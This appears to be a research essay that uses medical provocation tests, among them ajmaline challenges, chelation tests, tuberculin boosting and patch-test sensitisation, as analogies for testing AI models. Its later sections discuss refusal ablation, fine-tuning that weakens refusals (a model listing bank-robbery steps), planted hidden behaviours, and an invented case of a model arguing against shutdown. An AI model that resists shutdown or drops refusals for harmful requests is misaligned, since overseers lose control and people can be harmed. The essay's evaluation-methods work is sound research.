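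To settle the matter, cardiologists would need an independent way to establish who has the syndrome. But the only generally accepted sign is the spontaneous type 1 pattern, and the drug test is for people who don't show it. Researchers have therefore used substitute standards, which give different estimates of the test's sensitivity. Among carriers of an *SCN5A* variant known in their family, later studies put ajmaline's sensitivity at 76 to 80 percent, well below the 100 percent reported in 2000. Among patients whose pattern comes and goes, sensitivity is 100 percent for ajmaline and 68 percent for flecainide, another blocker.

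A French group tested people who link two affected relatives in a family tree and so, on a simple model of inheritance, must have passed the disorder on. Ajmaline detected all of them and flecainide 77 percent. Wilde and colleagues call the method elegant but suspect that it overstates sensitivity, because doctors seldom test the close relatives of someone with a negative result. The inheritance of Brugada syndrome is also more complicated than the method assumes. Wilde and colleagues still conclude that a negative ajmaline test makes the syndrome very unlikely.

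Without a gold standard, the definition of a disease can also hide a test's errors. From 2013, a drug-induced pattern was enough to diagnose Brugada syndrome, so by definition the test could not give a false positive. Viskin and colleagues ironically titled a 2015 article *Everybody has Brugada syndrome until proven otherwise*. Giving the drug to healthy people exposes this circularity. If 3 percent of them count as having the disease because they test positive, but hardly any of them will ever suffer from it, the definition is probably wrong.

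### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that an ajmaline test detects every case of Brugada syndrome (a sensitivity of 100 percent) and gives false positives in 3 percent of people without it. If 1 person in 2,000 has the syndrome and a health service tests 200,000 people at random, about 100 of them have it, and all of them test positive. Of the other 199,900, 3 percent also test positive, which is 5,997 people. Of the 6,097 people who test positive, 100 have the syndrome, so the positive predictive value is about 1.6 percent.

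Now suppose that doctors use the same drug and dose and read the ECG the same way, but test only people with strong reasons for suspicion, of whom 30 percent have the syndrome. Of every 1,000 people tested, 300 have it and test positive, and 21 of the other 700 (3 percent) also test positive. The predictive value is 300 out of 321, or about 93 percent.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Let p be the prior, the probability that a person has the condition before the test. Let s be the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Then:

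positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The ratio s/f measures how strong the evidence from a positive result is. Here it is 1 divided by 0.03, so a positive result multiplies the odds of having the syndrome by about 33. Odds of 1 to 1,999 become roughly 1 to 60, and odds of 3 to 7 become about 14 to 1.

The prior of 1 in 2,000 is an assumption, but 30 percent is plausible for a carefully selected group. A British study tested close relatives of people who had died suddenly without explanation, and almost 30 percent were positive. Tülümen and colleagues found the pattern in 42 percent of their patients, who had fainted without explanation, had a family history or had survived a cardiac arrest. These rates include false positives, so they aren't priors. But if the syndrome were as rare in these groups as in the general population and the false-positive rate were 3 percent, only about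 3 percent would have tested positive.

The false-positive rate may be different in the clinic, however, because healthy young volunteers are not representative of patients with palpitations or fainting, some of whom have other heart conditions that also slow conduction. If the rate among such patients were 27 percent, as it may be among people with AV nodal re-entrant tachycardia, a positive result would multiply the odds of having the condition by less than four. With a prior probability of 30 percent, the positive predictive value would fall from 93 to 61 percent. A control group therefore has to resemble the patients doctors will test, except that its members don't have the condition.

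The current scoring system, the modified Shanghai criteria, combines evidence more crudely. A probable or definite diagnosis requires 3.5 points. A spontaneous type 1 pattern scores 3.5, one that appears during a fever scores 3, and one brought out by a sodium channel blocker scores 2. Someone with a drug-induced pattern therefore needs other evidence, such as a close relative with a definite diagnosis (2 points) or an unexplained cardiac arrest (3 points). A harmful *SCN5A* variant adds only half a point, so with a drug-induced pattern it makes the syndrome only "possible".

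The difference in points reflects a difference in risk. Wilde and colleagues estimate that, among people without symptoms, 0.88 percent of those with a spontaneous pattern and 0.29 percent of those with a drug-induced one have dangerous arrhythmias each year. Martini and colleagues, who are more sceptical of the whole diagnosis, cite 0.38 and 0.06 percent from another analysis and note that about 0.1 percent of the general population die suddenly each year.

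The lower risk has at least two possible explanations. Everyone with a drug-induced pattern might have a mild form of the syndrome, or some might have it in full while the others are healthy people who happened to cross the threshold. The figures from Wilde and colleagues would fit the second explanation if a third of the drug-positive group had the full risk and the rest had none. Average event rates can't be used to tell these cases apart, although the difference matters a great deal to the patient. Martini and colleagues worry about healthy people who test positive, then have an arrhythmia induced in the laboratory, and are given an implanted defibrillator they never needed.

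Wilde and colleagues also raise the possibility that a positive test in a healthy person may reveal a real weakness that becomes dangerous only decades later. They compare this result with another ECG feature, which predicted sudden deaths 20 to 25 years later in a Finnish cohort. No comparable follow-up exists for the drug test. For now, they consider the test inappropriate for screening people who have no symptoms, no family history and no suggestive ECG.

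### Provoking a normal heart until it misfires

Cardiologists can also provoke the heart with electricity. They pass a wire into the right ventricle, pace the heart at a steady rate, and add one or more extra beats, moving each one earlier until the muscle no longer responds. In patients with a history of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the main pumping chambers, this often triggers the arrhythmia. When a few extra beats did not trigger it, cardiologists began to add more.

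*Results of a ventricular stimulation protocol* reports a test that used up to four extra beats on 52 people with no known or suspected ventricular arrhythmia, 35 of whom had no structural heart disease. The stimulation induced an arrhythmia in 31 of the 52 (60 percent). Five went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, and needed an electric shock. None of the 52 had a spontaneous arrhythmia over an average of 14 months afterwards.

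Brugada, Green and Abdollah compared this group with 50 patients who had a documented ventricular arrhythmia. Stimulation reproduced the documented arrhythmia in 44 of the 50, and in 88 percent of those 44 it took one or two extra beats. In the group without a history, 70 percent of the induced arrhythmias took three or four extra beats.

We can work out from these figures that if the cardiologists had stopped at two extra beats, they would have had positive results in about 39 of the 50 patients (78 percent) and 9 of the 52 others (17 percent). Going on to four raised the proportions to 88 and 60 percent, which identified five more patients but also produced 22 more false positives. Positive results went from more than four times as common in patients as in the others to about one and a half times as common.

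The kind of arrhythmia also mattered. Of the 31 arrhythmias in people without a history, 24 were brief runs in which the beats kept changing shape, and only two were tachycardias with a single repeating shape. Brugada and colleagues concluded that fibrillation and brief runs of changing shape are nonspecific responses to aggressive stimulation. A sustained tachycardia of uniform shape is better evidence because, according to *Development and clinical value of programmed ventricular stimulation in coronary artery disease*, it requires a scar in the heart muscle, around which the signal can circulate.

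Cardiologists learned from this to limit the provocation in advance, to record how much provocation each response required, and to check whether a normal heart can also produce the induced arrhythmia. *Programmed ventricular stimulation for risk stratification in symptomatic athletes*, for example, used at most three extra beats, allowed none within 200 milliseconds of the one before, and gave no adrenaline-like drug, because such drugs make nonspecific arrhythmias easier to induce. But cardiologists have never agreed on a standard protocol, so a patient who is "inducible" in one hospital might not be in another.

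### Comparing provoked with provoked

Some clinics test for metal poisoning by giving the patient a chelating agent, a drug that binds to metals and carries them out in the urine. Doctors use these drugs to treat poisoning. The clinics reason that someone with a large hidden store of mercury or lead will excrete a lot of it after a dose.

Frumkin, Manning and colleagues (2001), in *Diagnostic Chelation Challenge with DMSA*, tested 119 former workers from a Georgia chemical plant where mercury levels in the air had been high, and 101 local people who had never worked with mercury. Everyone collected their urine for 24 hours before the test and again after two doses of the chelating agent DMSA. Mercury excretion over 24 hours rose from 4.6 to 7.9 micrograms in the former workers and from 3.9 to 7.7 micrograms in the comparison group. More than half of the 15 people who responded most strongly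 had never been exposed at work.

Chelation may still be able to detect mercury in some cases, despite this result. The workers had left the plant an average of six years earlier, and the body clears half its mercury in a month or two, so many may have had little left to find. Frumkin and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation. But the unexposed group's results show that a rise after the drug is normal, because almost everyone carries some mercury from food and other everyday sources, and the drug brings some of it out.

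Clinics then often compare the provoked result with the normal range for people who took no drug. Hoet, Haufroid and Lison (2020), in *Heavy metal chelation tests*, call this comparison "nonsense". Frumkin and colleagues put the upper limit of normal at about 12 micrograms of mercury in 24 hours without DMSA and about 20 with it. Someone who excretes 15 micrograms after taking DMSA is therefore within the normal range for people who have taken it, but looks poisoned when the clinic uses the range for people who haven't.

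Hoet and colleagues describe a Belgian man with nerve damage whose ordinary blood and urine tests were normal on two occasions. His doctor then gave him two chelating agents by drip and sent his urine to a laboratory, which mistakenly compared it with norms for unprovoked urine. By those norms, his copper was ten times the maximum, his mercury eight times and his lead seven times. He was diagnosed with severe poisoning, although two surveys of his workplace had found no significant exposure. He then began chelation every four weeks, which put him at risk of a copper deficiency that could have worsened his nerve damage.

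The remedy is to take the normal range from people without unusual exposure who are given the same drug, at the same dose and with the same collection period. *Clinical Evaluation of a Lead Mobilization Test* did something close to this for lead, testing 40 controls and 40 exposed people before and after an identical dose of DMSA. No such range exists for most metals and most chelating agents, and clinics use so many different protocols that a range from one would not apply to another. The American College of Medical Toxicology advised against the tests in 2009 and 2017.

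### Reacting to the placebo

In food allergy tests, people can react even when they haven't eaten the food. In an open food challenge, the patient knowingly eats the suspect food in increasing amounts while a doctor or nurse watches for symptoms. Patients who expect a reaction may feel sick or itchy from anxiety, and a rash may flare up by coincidence. The review *Diagnostic evaluation of food-related allergic diseases* gives false-positive rates of 20.5 to 71 percent for open challenges.

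Allergists who need a more reliable answer hide the food in something else and, on another occasion, give a placebo that looks and tastes the same. Neither the patient nor the observer knows which is which. In *Standardization of double blind placebo controlled food challenge with soy*, 138 adults, nearly all of them sensitised to birch pollen, were given both. Visible or measurable signs appeared in 46 percent after soy and in 22 percent after the placebo. Symptoms that only the patient could feel appeared in 65 percent after soy and in 41 percent after the placebo.

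The rate of placebo reactions in food challenges varies widely. *Will Oral Food Challenges Still Be Part of Allergy Care* gives a typical figure of 3 percent. At the *4th Pediatric Allergy and Asthma Meeting (PAAM)* (2016), a Dutch hospital reported on 374 blinded milk challenges in children, in which 56 of the 197 children with negative results had reacted to the placebo. Most children in this group had vague, delayed symptoms, which are harder to distinguish from everyday ailments than sudden hives are.

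In a large group, subtracting the placebo rate from the soy rate gives a fair estimate of how many reactions the soy caused, about 24 in every 100 people here. Comparison with a single placebo day is less reliable for an individual patient. Suppose a patient isn't allergic to soy but has a 22 percent chance of showing some sign on any test day, whatever the food. The probability that this patient reacts on the soy day but not the placebo day, and so looks allergic, is 0.22 × 0.78, or about 17 percent. With two soy days and two placebo days, the probability of reacting on both soy days and neither placebo day falls to about 3 percent. This is presumably why some allergists think several doses of each may be necessary to reach a specificity of around 95 percent.

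Testers can also be stricter about what they count. *Standardized food challenges are subject to variability in interpretation of clinical symptoms* examines peanut challenges in which staff mixed placebos at random among the rising doses. Milder symptoms that only the patient could feel, such as an itching mouth, had to recur at three doses in a row to count.

A placebo, or sham intervention, reproduces everything about the test except the active ingredient. It can detect false positives caused by nerves, coincidence or an observer who expects a rash, but not those that the active ingredient itself produces in people without the condition. If Ensam and colleagues had injected their volunteers with salt water instead of ajmaline, probably none would have shown the type 1 pattern, and ajmaline would have looked perfectly specific. They found the three false positives because they gave the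 real drug to people with no sign of the syndrome.

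## How do clinicians tell a test that uncovers a condition from one that causes it?

Unlike an ajmaline test, some tests and treatments can leave a lasting change. A doctor who sees a new sign afterwards has to decide whether the patient already had the condition or whether it is iatrogenic, meaning that the test or treatment caused it.

### A skin test that revives an old immune response

The tuberculin skin test checks for infection with the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which causes no symptoms in most people who carry it. A nurse injects a little protein from the bacterium into the skin of the forearm. If the person has an immune response to the bacterium, T cells (immune cells that recognise the protein) gather at the site and a firm swelling forms within two or three days. In healthy adults at low risk, Canadian doctors count a swelling of 10 millimetres or more as positive.

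This response can fade over the years. Someone who caught the infection long ago may have little or no swelling at a first test, but the injection stimulates the remaining T cells, and a second test can produce a much larger swelling. Doctors call this boosting. Campbell, Pease and colleagues warn in *Chapter 4 of the Canadian Tuberculosis Standards* that boosting is easy to confuse with conversion, a change from negative to positive that results from a new infection.

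Suppose a nurse's tuberculin skin test produces a 3-millimetre swelling when she joins a hospital and a 14-millimetre swelling a year later. The Canadian standards define a conversion as a swelling of at least 10 millimetres after an earlier one of less than 5, so she appears to have caught tuberculosis at work. But if she had a forgotten infection in childhood, the first test may have boosted her response, in which case she would have had the same result after a year at home.

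Hospitals deal with this by testing new staff twice before any exposure, one to four weeks apart. Boosting takes about a week to develop, so a shorter gap could miss it. A longer gap would leave time for a new infection to show, since conversion happens three to eight weeks after exposure. If the nurse's second test gives 14 millimetres, her work on the ward can't be the reason. If it gives 3 millimetres and a test a year later gives 14, Sanofi Pasteur's *TUBERSOL Package Insert*, the label for a common tuberculin product, advises doctors to treat her as newly infected.

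*Tuberculin Skin Test and Boosted Reactions among Newly Employed Healthcare Workers* found boosted reactions in 79 of 556 people (14 percent), which is common enough to matter. The rate was 32 percent among those with a first swelling of 5 to 9 millimetres and 7 percent among those with none, so a small first swelling helped predict boosting.

The two-step baseline does not catch every case of boosting. Bass (2001), in *The Tuberculin Skin Test*, notes that people who have had BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, may continue to boost after the second test, and that no practical method detects this. A blood test that is not boosted by a previous skin test can help. *Using ELISPOT to Expose False Positive Skin Test Conversion in Tuberculosis Contacts* reports that, among people in The Gambia who lived near a tuberculosis patient, apparent conversions were more common in older people and those with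 a BCG scar, as expected if some were boosted. The study's blood test results were consistent with a distinction between boosted and newly infected people.

According to Bass, the standard dose of tuberculin is too weak to create the response in someone who was never infected, although it is strong enough to revive a response that has faded. Sanofi Pasteur likewise states that repeated testing does not sensitise uninfected people. In *Absence of interferon-gamma release assay conversion following tuberculin skin testing*, 16 medical students with no vaccination or known exposure had a skin test, and their blood tests were still negative six and ten weeks later. This is weak support by itself, because zero conversions in 16 people is compatible with a true conversion rate as high as 17 percent, and the researchers did not repeat the skin test.

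So a boosted reaction shows that the person already had some immunity, but not where it came from, because BCG and harmless relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium can also produce it. Sanofi Pasteur advises doctors to regard a boosted swelling of 10 millimetres or more as a sign of past tuberculosis infection. Campbell and colleagues are more cautious and leave the decision on treatment to the individual case. They report that elderly people who turned positive only on the second test had about half the risk of tuberculosis of those who were positive on the first. We would expect this if many of the boosted people had never had tuberculosis, although a weaker or older infection could also explain it.

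Follow-up could separate these possibilities, but only with a large number of people. In *The presence of a booster phenomenon among contacts of active pulmonary tuberculosis*, 28 of 455 people boosted, and none of the 28 developed tuberculosis within two years. Campbell and colleagues put the yearly risk for adult contacts with a positive test at 0.8 to 3.7 percent. Even at the higher figure, there would be about a 12 percent chance of no cases among 28 people in two years.

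### A patch test that can create the allergy

Tuberculin is too weak to create the response it tests for, but some chemicals in allergy tests are strong enough to cause the allergy they test for. *European Society of Contact Dermatitis Guideline for Diagnostic Patch Testing* (Uter, Aerts and colleagues, 2026) describes how a contact allergy, such as an allergy to hair dye, develops in two phases. In the first, sensitisation, the chemical enters the skin and T cells specific to it multiply, without any visible sign. In the second, elicitation, the person touches the chemical again and gets a rash. A patch test is meant to cause only elicitation. The doctor tapes small amounts of suspect chemicals to the skin, typically for two days, and looks for a rash over the following week. Very occasionally, though, the patch sensitises someone who had no allergy.

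The timing of the rash helps to show whether a patch test revealed an allergy or caused it. A person who is already allergic has T cells that respond to the substance and usually reacts within a few days. Someone who is not allergic has to produce these cells first, so a rash generally takes at least 10 to 14 days to appear. If the doctor then repeats the test and the rash comes within the normal few days, the first patch probably caused the allergy. Uter and colleagues add that a reaction to the same preparation diluted 10 to 100 times makes this explanation more likely.

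Doctors can tell whether a patch test revealed an allergy or caused it because creating an allergy takes longer than eliciting a reaction from an existing one. Philosophers would call a patch that causes the allergy a slow "fink", meaning a test that creates the disposition it is meant to detect. The doctor can tell that this has happened because the reaction is delayed. An electro-fink that made a wire live instantly would produce no such delay.

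Even so, a patient who has a late rash and then a quick one may already have had a weak allergy that the first patch boosted, and Uter and colleagues accept that retesting cannot rule this out. *Extended fragrance ingredients surveillance study (EFISS)*, a stricter protocol for testing perfume ingredients, bars researchers from automatically taking a late reaction as proof of sensitisation, even after a quick positive retest, because the smallest dose that provokes a rash can vary considerably. Some substances, such as gold salts and corticosteroids, also commonly produce late rashes in people who were already allergic to them.

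Para-phenylenediamine (PPD), an ingredient of permanent hair dyes, has caused the most concern. In *Late reactions to the patch-test preparations para-phenylenediamine and epoxy resin*, Hillen, Jappe and colleagues (2006) followed 1,428 patients for three weeks after their patch tests. In 21 (1.5 percent), a reaction to PPD first appeared on the seventh day or later. Seven of the 21 were retested, and the results suggested that the first test had sensitised five. If the same proportion held for all 21, the test would have sensitised about 1 percent of the patients. None of the 638 patients with usable results for nickel had a late reaction to it, so wearing a patch was not enough to cause one.

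In *Is there a risk of active sensitization to PPD by patch testing*, Thyssen, Menné and colleagues looked for lasting sensitisation in the general population. They patch-tested 567 people in 1990, of whom one reacted to PPD, and retested 365 people eight years later, of whom none reacted. If the first test had permanently sensitised 1 percent of those retested, we would expect about four reactions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 percent. The risk may therefore be lower outside allergy clinics. Alternatively, some people may have become sensitised but lost the allergy by 1998.

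Doctors have responded by changing the dose. All but one of the late reactions in the German study followed patches worn for 48 hours, although about a third of the patients wore theirs for only 24 hours. Hillen and colleagues suggested a shorter exposure or a lower concentration, and their research group removed the 1 percent PPD preparation from the German standard series. The European series still includes it. Uter and colleagues consider sensitisation by standard patches very rare and think the benefits of testing far outweigh the risk.

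### Mania that begins on an antidepressant

With some treatments, doctors cannot use a second test or a known delay. For example, a person with depression may start an antidepressant and become manic, with extreme energy, little need for sleep and reckless plans. Mania is the defining feature of bipolar I disorder, and most patients with the disorder also have periods of depression. The drug may have triggered the first manic episode of a bipolar disorder the patient already had, or it may have caused mania in someone who would never otherwise have had it.

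When a drug triggers mania, it may plausibly be revealing latent bipolar disorder, because bipolar disorder often starts with depression and may be hard to distinguish from ordinary (unipolar) depression until the first mania. *Depression Preceding Diagnosis of Bipolar Disorder* reviews studies that followed people first diagnosed with depression. In a Swiss cohort, about 1 percent a year developed mania from the fifth year onward, and another 0.5 percent developed hypomania, its milder form. In another study, which followed patients for an average of 17.5 years, 7.5 percent had a first mania and 12.2 percent a first hypomania. Patients who developed either were more likely to have had slight hypomanic symptoms during their depression. So some people who become manic on a drug would presumably have become manic anyway.

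People who think antidepressants cause mania, rather than reveal bipolar disorder, point to how often it appears during treatment. Baldessarini, Faedda and colleagues compared the rate of switches from depression to mania on antidepressants with the rate at which doctors changed a patient's diagnosis from depression to bipolar disorder, in *Antidepressant-associated mood-switching and transition from unipolar major depression to bipolar disorder*. A Psychiatric Times article, *"Switching" of Mood From Depression to Mania With Antidepressants*, describes a "large apparent excess" of switches on antidepressants over spontaneous changes of diagnosis. If the drugs only uncovered bipolar disorder, most people who switched should eventually receive that diagnosis, and the gap would be hard to explain. But doctors may see patients on medication more often and so notice more episodes of mania, and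 they may not change the diagnosis after a brief episode.

Studies that compare patients who take antidepressants with those who don't show a smaller effect. *Do antidepressants increase the risk of mania and bipolar disorder* found 10.9 new cases per 1,000 patients per year overall. With antidepressants, the rate was 11 to 47 percent higher, depending on the drug. The association held after adjusting for age and gender, but that would not account for differences in how ill the patients were. If early bipolar disorder causes worse depression, doctors will prescribe more antidepressants to people who would have become manic anyway.

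Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign the drug by chance. *Antidepressant Use and Risk of Manic Episodes in Children and Adolescents* notes that, among adults with unipolar depression, trials found no clinically meaningful difference in mania between placebo and either of two major classes of antidepressant. This counts against a large effect in the average patient. But trials are often short and may exclude the people most prone to mania, so they could miss a real effect in a small group.

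Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a patient qualifies for a diagnosis of bipolar disorder if a full manic episode begins during antidepressant treatment and continues beyond the drug's physiological effect. *From Unipolar to Bipolar* applies this rule to an elderly man who became manic after nine years of treatment for depression. His mania continued after he stopped taking the antidepressant mirtazapine, and it ended only when doctors gave him an antipsychotic and a mood stabiliser. His doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder and noted that he had taken mirtazapine for many years without mania, which makes a direct effect of the drug less likely.

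The rule is good at excluding mania that depends on having the drug in the body, but less good at showing that the disorder was there before treatment. If the drug had started a lasting change in the brain, the mania would also continue after the drug had gone, and the patient would get the same diagnosis. The rule can also miss bipolar disorder, because manic episodes eventually end even in people who have it, and one might happen to end soon after the last dose.

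Long follow-up of treated and untreated groups could show whether a drug reveals a condition or causes it. Suppose that 8 in 100 people with depression would become manic within 15 years without any drug. If antidepressants only bring the first episode forward, more people in the treated group will become manic in the first two years, but the group's total by year 15 will also be about 8 in 100. If the drugs create new cases, the total might reach 12 in 100 and stay above that of the untreated group. A two-year study could not distinguish these possibilities, because it would find more mania in the treated group either way.

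To treat a patient, a doctor may not need to know whether a drug revealed the condition or caused it. Someone who is still manic a month after stopping the drug needs care either way. The distinction matters more when the doctor decides whether other patients can safely take the drug.

### Interviews that suggest their own answers

Psychotherapists have faced the same problem with the questions they ask patients. In dissociative identity disorder (DID), a person appears to have two or more distinct identities, often with memory gaps between them. Some patients first show these identities in therapy, after a therapist asks to speak to another "part" of them, sometimes under hypnosis. Others recall childhood abuse for the first time. During the 1990s, psychologists and psychiatrists argued fiercely over whether such therapy uncovered these identities and memories or created them.

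In the trauma model of dissociative identity disorder, the identities form in childhood as a defence against severe abuse, and the therapist uncovers them. In the sociocognitive model, the patient learns a role from the therapist and the culture. *Fact or Factitious?* quotes the psychologist Nicholas Spanos, who held that the patient only has to understand a few rules, such as "Behave as if you are two (or more) separate people", and change identity at a signal. He argued that the classic symptoms then follow without direct instruction, which would mean that a therapist could cause the disorder without describing it.

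The best evidence for this position comes from experiments on memory. Hypnosis tends to make people more confident in what they recall without making it correspondingly more accurate. Psychologists have also repeatedly interviewed adults about a childhood event that their families say never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping centre, and a minority came to describe it as a memory. The psychologists have good reason to think the event did not happen, so they can count false memories directly. But getting lost is much less serious than years of abuse, and having a false memory is very different from having a disorder. The experiments show that suggestion can create a false memory, but not how often it has done so in therapy.

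Several kinds of evidence support the trauma model. *Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder* cites a meta-analysis that found strong associations between dissociation and abuse by caregivers. Many such studies ask adults about their childhoods, which is a weakness because the accuracy of those memories is part of the dispute. Studies that follow children over time are better. According to *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, such studies also support the link with trauma, and patients with DID are not especially prone to fantasy.

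The same paper reports that healthy women and actors could not reproduce the patients' bodily responses or patterns of brain activity, even when researchers instructed and motivated them to imitate the patients' identities. This is good evidence against deliberate pretence but weaker evidence against the sociocognitive model, since a patient who has sincerely lived a role for years might differ from an actor who has rehearsed it briefly. *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder* proposes a further comparison. If the trauma model is right, patients with DID should resemble people with post-traumatic stress disorder and differ from people who simulate DID. But patients could also resemble people with post-traumatic stress disorder if abuse caused their distress and a therapist later shaped it into separate identities.

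The paper on resting-state activity also objects that no study has shown therapy creating a genuine case of DID. This is a fair objection to treating the sociocognitive model as proven. But trying to induce the disorder in healthy people would be unethical, so the most direct experiment will never be done, and we can learn little from its absence. *Beyond the Impasse* describes more recent positions on both sides as more nuanced and the debate as far from settled.

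No rule for memories that emerge in therapy is as clear as the two-step skin test, but interviewers can ask open questions and record the first interview, before anyone has suggested an answer. They can also look for diaries, medical notes or witnesses from before the therapy began. Like the hospital's baseline, these precautions provide evidence that the later procedure could not have affected. Many American courts also restrict testimony from witnesses whose memories emerged under hypnosis.

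### What is different about a model

A doctor has only one copy of each patient, so Hillen and colleagues could not observe the same patient with and without the PPD patch. A first skin test can also change the result of the second. A developer, by contrast, can save the shipped weights, alter a copy, and return to the original as often as necessary. In the invented case, the 1,000 conversations before fine-tuning did not change the weights, so the baseline could not have boosted the later result. The tester can also give one copy the real fine-tuning and another a sham version to measure how the content of the training changed this particular model.

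Even an exact baseline doesn't show whether a test uncovered a condition or caused it. The nurse's first test correctly recorded a 3-millimetre swelling, but she may still have had an old infection. Similarly, comparing copies of a model can show that fine-tuning caused the change in behaviour, but not whether it revived an old disposition or created a new one.

The DSM-5 rule has no good counterpart for models because it relies on the body clearing the drug, whereas fine-tuned weights stay the same until someone changes them. If a tester restores the saved weights, the arguments against shutdown will stop whether they were latent or installed. The tester could instead train the altered model to refuse again and see whether the arguments disappear, but this second intervention might suppress a tendency that the first one created.

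The delay in the patch test roughly corresponds to the amount of training. A tendency that a model already has might appear after fewer examples, and the models with a planted behaviour in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* did learn to show it broadly sooner than their controls. Dermatologists know roughly how long a new allergy takes to develop, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many examples a language model needs to acquire a new tendency, and the number probably differs between models and tendencies.

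Dose is a more serious problem for the analogy. The tuberculin test is informative because its dose can revive an immune response but is too weak to create one. Fine-tuning, however, is one way developers give models their tendencies. A tester who fine-tunes a model on 500 examples therefore can't assume that the dose is too weak to create the tendency, and would have to show that models known to lack it don't show the behaviour after the same training.

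Models known to have or lack a tendency are much easier to obtain than patients known to have or lack a condition. Latent tuberculosis, like Brugada syndrome, has no gold-standard test, as Campbell and colleagues point out, and doctors may not infect volunteers to measure the accuracy of existing tests. A developer can plant a tendency in one copy of a model, leave it out of another, hide it in the first with refusal training, and apply the same intervention to both. The results give true-positive and false-positive rates for that kind of tendency. It is harder to establish whether these rates also hold for tendencies that models pick up from ordinary training, since planted tendencies may be stronger or simpler.

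## Do tendencies that appear after refusals are reduced belong to the original model?

Testers have three main ways to obtain a model that refuses less. They can ablate refusal in the shipped model, fine-tune that model, or, if they work for the developer, train a separate helpful-only version. Each method produces a model that answers most disallowed requests, but each could introduce new behaviour in a different way.

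Refusal ablation gives the model no examples to learn from, so the main risk is that it disturbs other behaviour that depended on the direction it removes. A tester can't tell from the procedure itself which behaviour this might be.

Fine-tuning can disturb a model too, and the model may learn something broader from the examples. Even harmless instruction data show an assistant that does whatever people ask. A tester can at least read the examples and consider what else they might teach.

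OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o shares some of its training with the shipped model, but the two were then trained differently, so a difference in their behavior could come from something either learned after that point. The label "helpful-only" also doesn't guarantee full compliance, since Wang and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3-mini that still refused in some domains.

The best place to start is with plain compliance, where the case for a latent tendency is strongest.

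### Does the model forget what is harmful?

Fine-tuning on harmless data makes some models answer requests they used to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, it began to list the steps, but it still refused when the same training used maths word problems instead.

Nothing in either data set suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. The model presumably already had the knowledge to plan a robbery and a general habit of answering questions, and its refusals stopped it from applying that habit to this question. But the training might also have made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In that case it would be answering out of something like ignorance, which the training would have created.

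Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this explanation on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The fine-tuning used five harmless data sets covering general instructions, programming, maths and medicine. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

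To find out whether a model still distinguished harmful requests, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates a score from the model's internal activity h:

score = w·h + b

They chose w and b so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low in the original model. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned versions, which tests whether the distinction is still in the same direction. A new probe fitted to each version could have found the distinction even if training had moved it to a different direction.

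They measured the separation between the two groups of requests as

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

and divided each version's d′ by the original model's. A result of 1 means that the probe works as well as before. At the last word of the request, the result was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. One of these versions complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests, and its activity still distinguished them from harmless ones.

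At the last position before the answer begins, by contrast, versions whose refusals had weakened kept a median of only 0.38 of the original separation, while the others kept 0.87. Typically, the gap between the two means had shrunk to 0.53 of its original size and the scores had spread out by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes would leave about 0.41 of the separation. The more a version's compliance had risen, the more separation it had lost. Within a single version, the harmful requests that the model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

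These results fit the idea that fine-tuning uncovers compliance. Fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of the request largely intact and changes the processing at the stage where refusal would begin. Cao and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the compliance, since the two might only be correlated. They also point out that the model may not use the information a probe finds in its activity.

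The near-perfect figures depend partly on the choice of requests. The probe was less accurate, even in the original models, on requests from sources it had not been fitted to. On those requests, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation measured at the end of the request. Harmless training also disturbed things other than refusal. A second frozen probe, for whether a request was longer than usual, lost over a quarter of the separation measured just before the answer, even in versions that refused as much as before.

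The result is about what the model knows, and a model can know that a request is harmful without being disposed to do harm. An obedient model and a malicious one would both have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the probe could work equally well on either. The evidence that compliance was latent therefore does not show that behaviour nobody requested, such as the arguments against shutdown in the invented case, was also latent.

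### Detecting an injected concept

Refusal ablation can also improve a model's performance at a task unrelated to harmful requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers steer a model by adding the direction for a concept, such as bread, to its activity. They tell the model that they do this in half of the trials and ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A "yes" counts as a hit if they injected a concept and as a false alarm if they did not.

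At a modest steering strength, the unaltered Gemma 3 27B had a hit rate of 10.8 percent and no false alarms. After refusal ablation, the hit rate rose to 63.8 percent and the false-alarm rate to 7.3 percent. The model also named the right concept in 24.1 percent of the trials with an injection, up from 4.6 percent.

With injections in half of the trials, ablation raised the share of correct answers from about 55 to 78 percent. That share would have stayed about the same if ablation had only made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, because false alarms would have risen about as much as hits. After ablation, about one in ten "yes" answers was a false alarm, so a "yes" was somewhat less reliable than before, but a "no" was more reliable.

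The two pairs of rates are compatible with ablation having lowered the model's threshold for saying "yes" without making it more sensitive. Suppose that an internal signal of disturbance varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, that an injection shifts the whole curve upwards, and that the model says "yes" when the signal passes a threshold. The rates after ablation would then imply a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. With the same shift and a threshold strict enough to allow only 10.8 percent hits, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.1 percent, which could easily be measured as zero.

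Other evidence suggests that the model already had the ability before ablation. At twice the steering strength, the unaltered model detected injections in 38 percent of trials on average, still without false alarms, so ablation increased an ability that was visible without it. The researchers traced part of the mechanism to internal features that promote the answer "no" by default and become less active when someone injects a concept. These features behaved much the same in the unaltered and ablated models.

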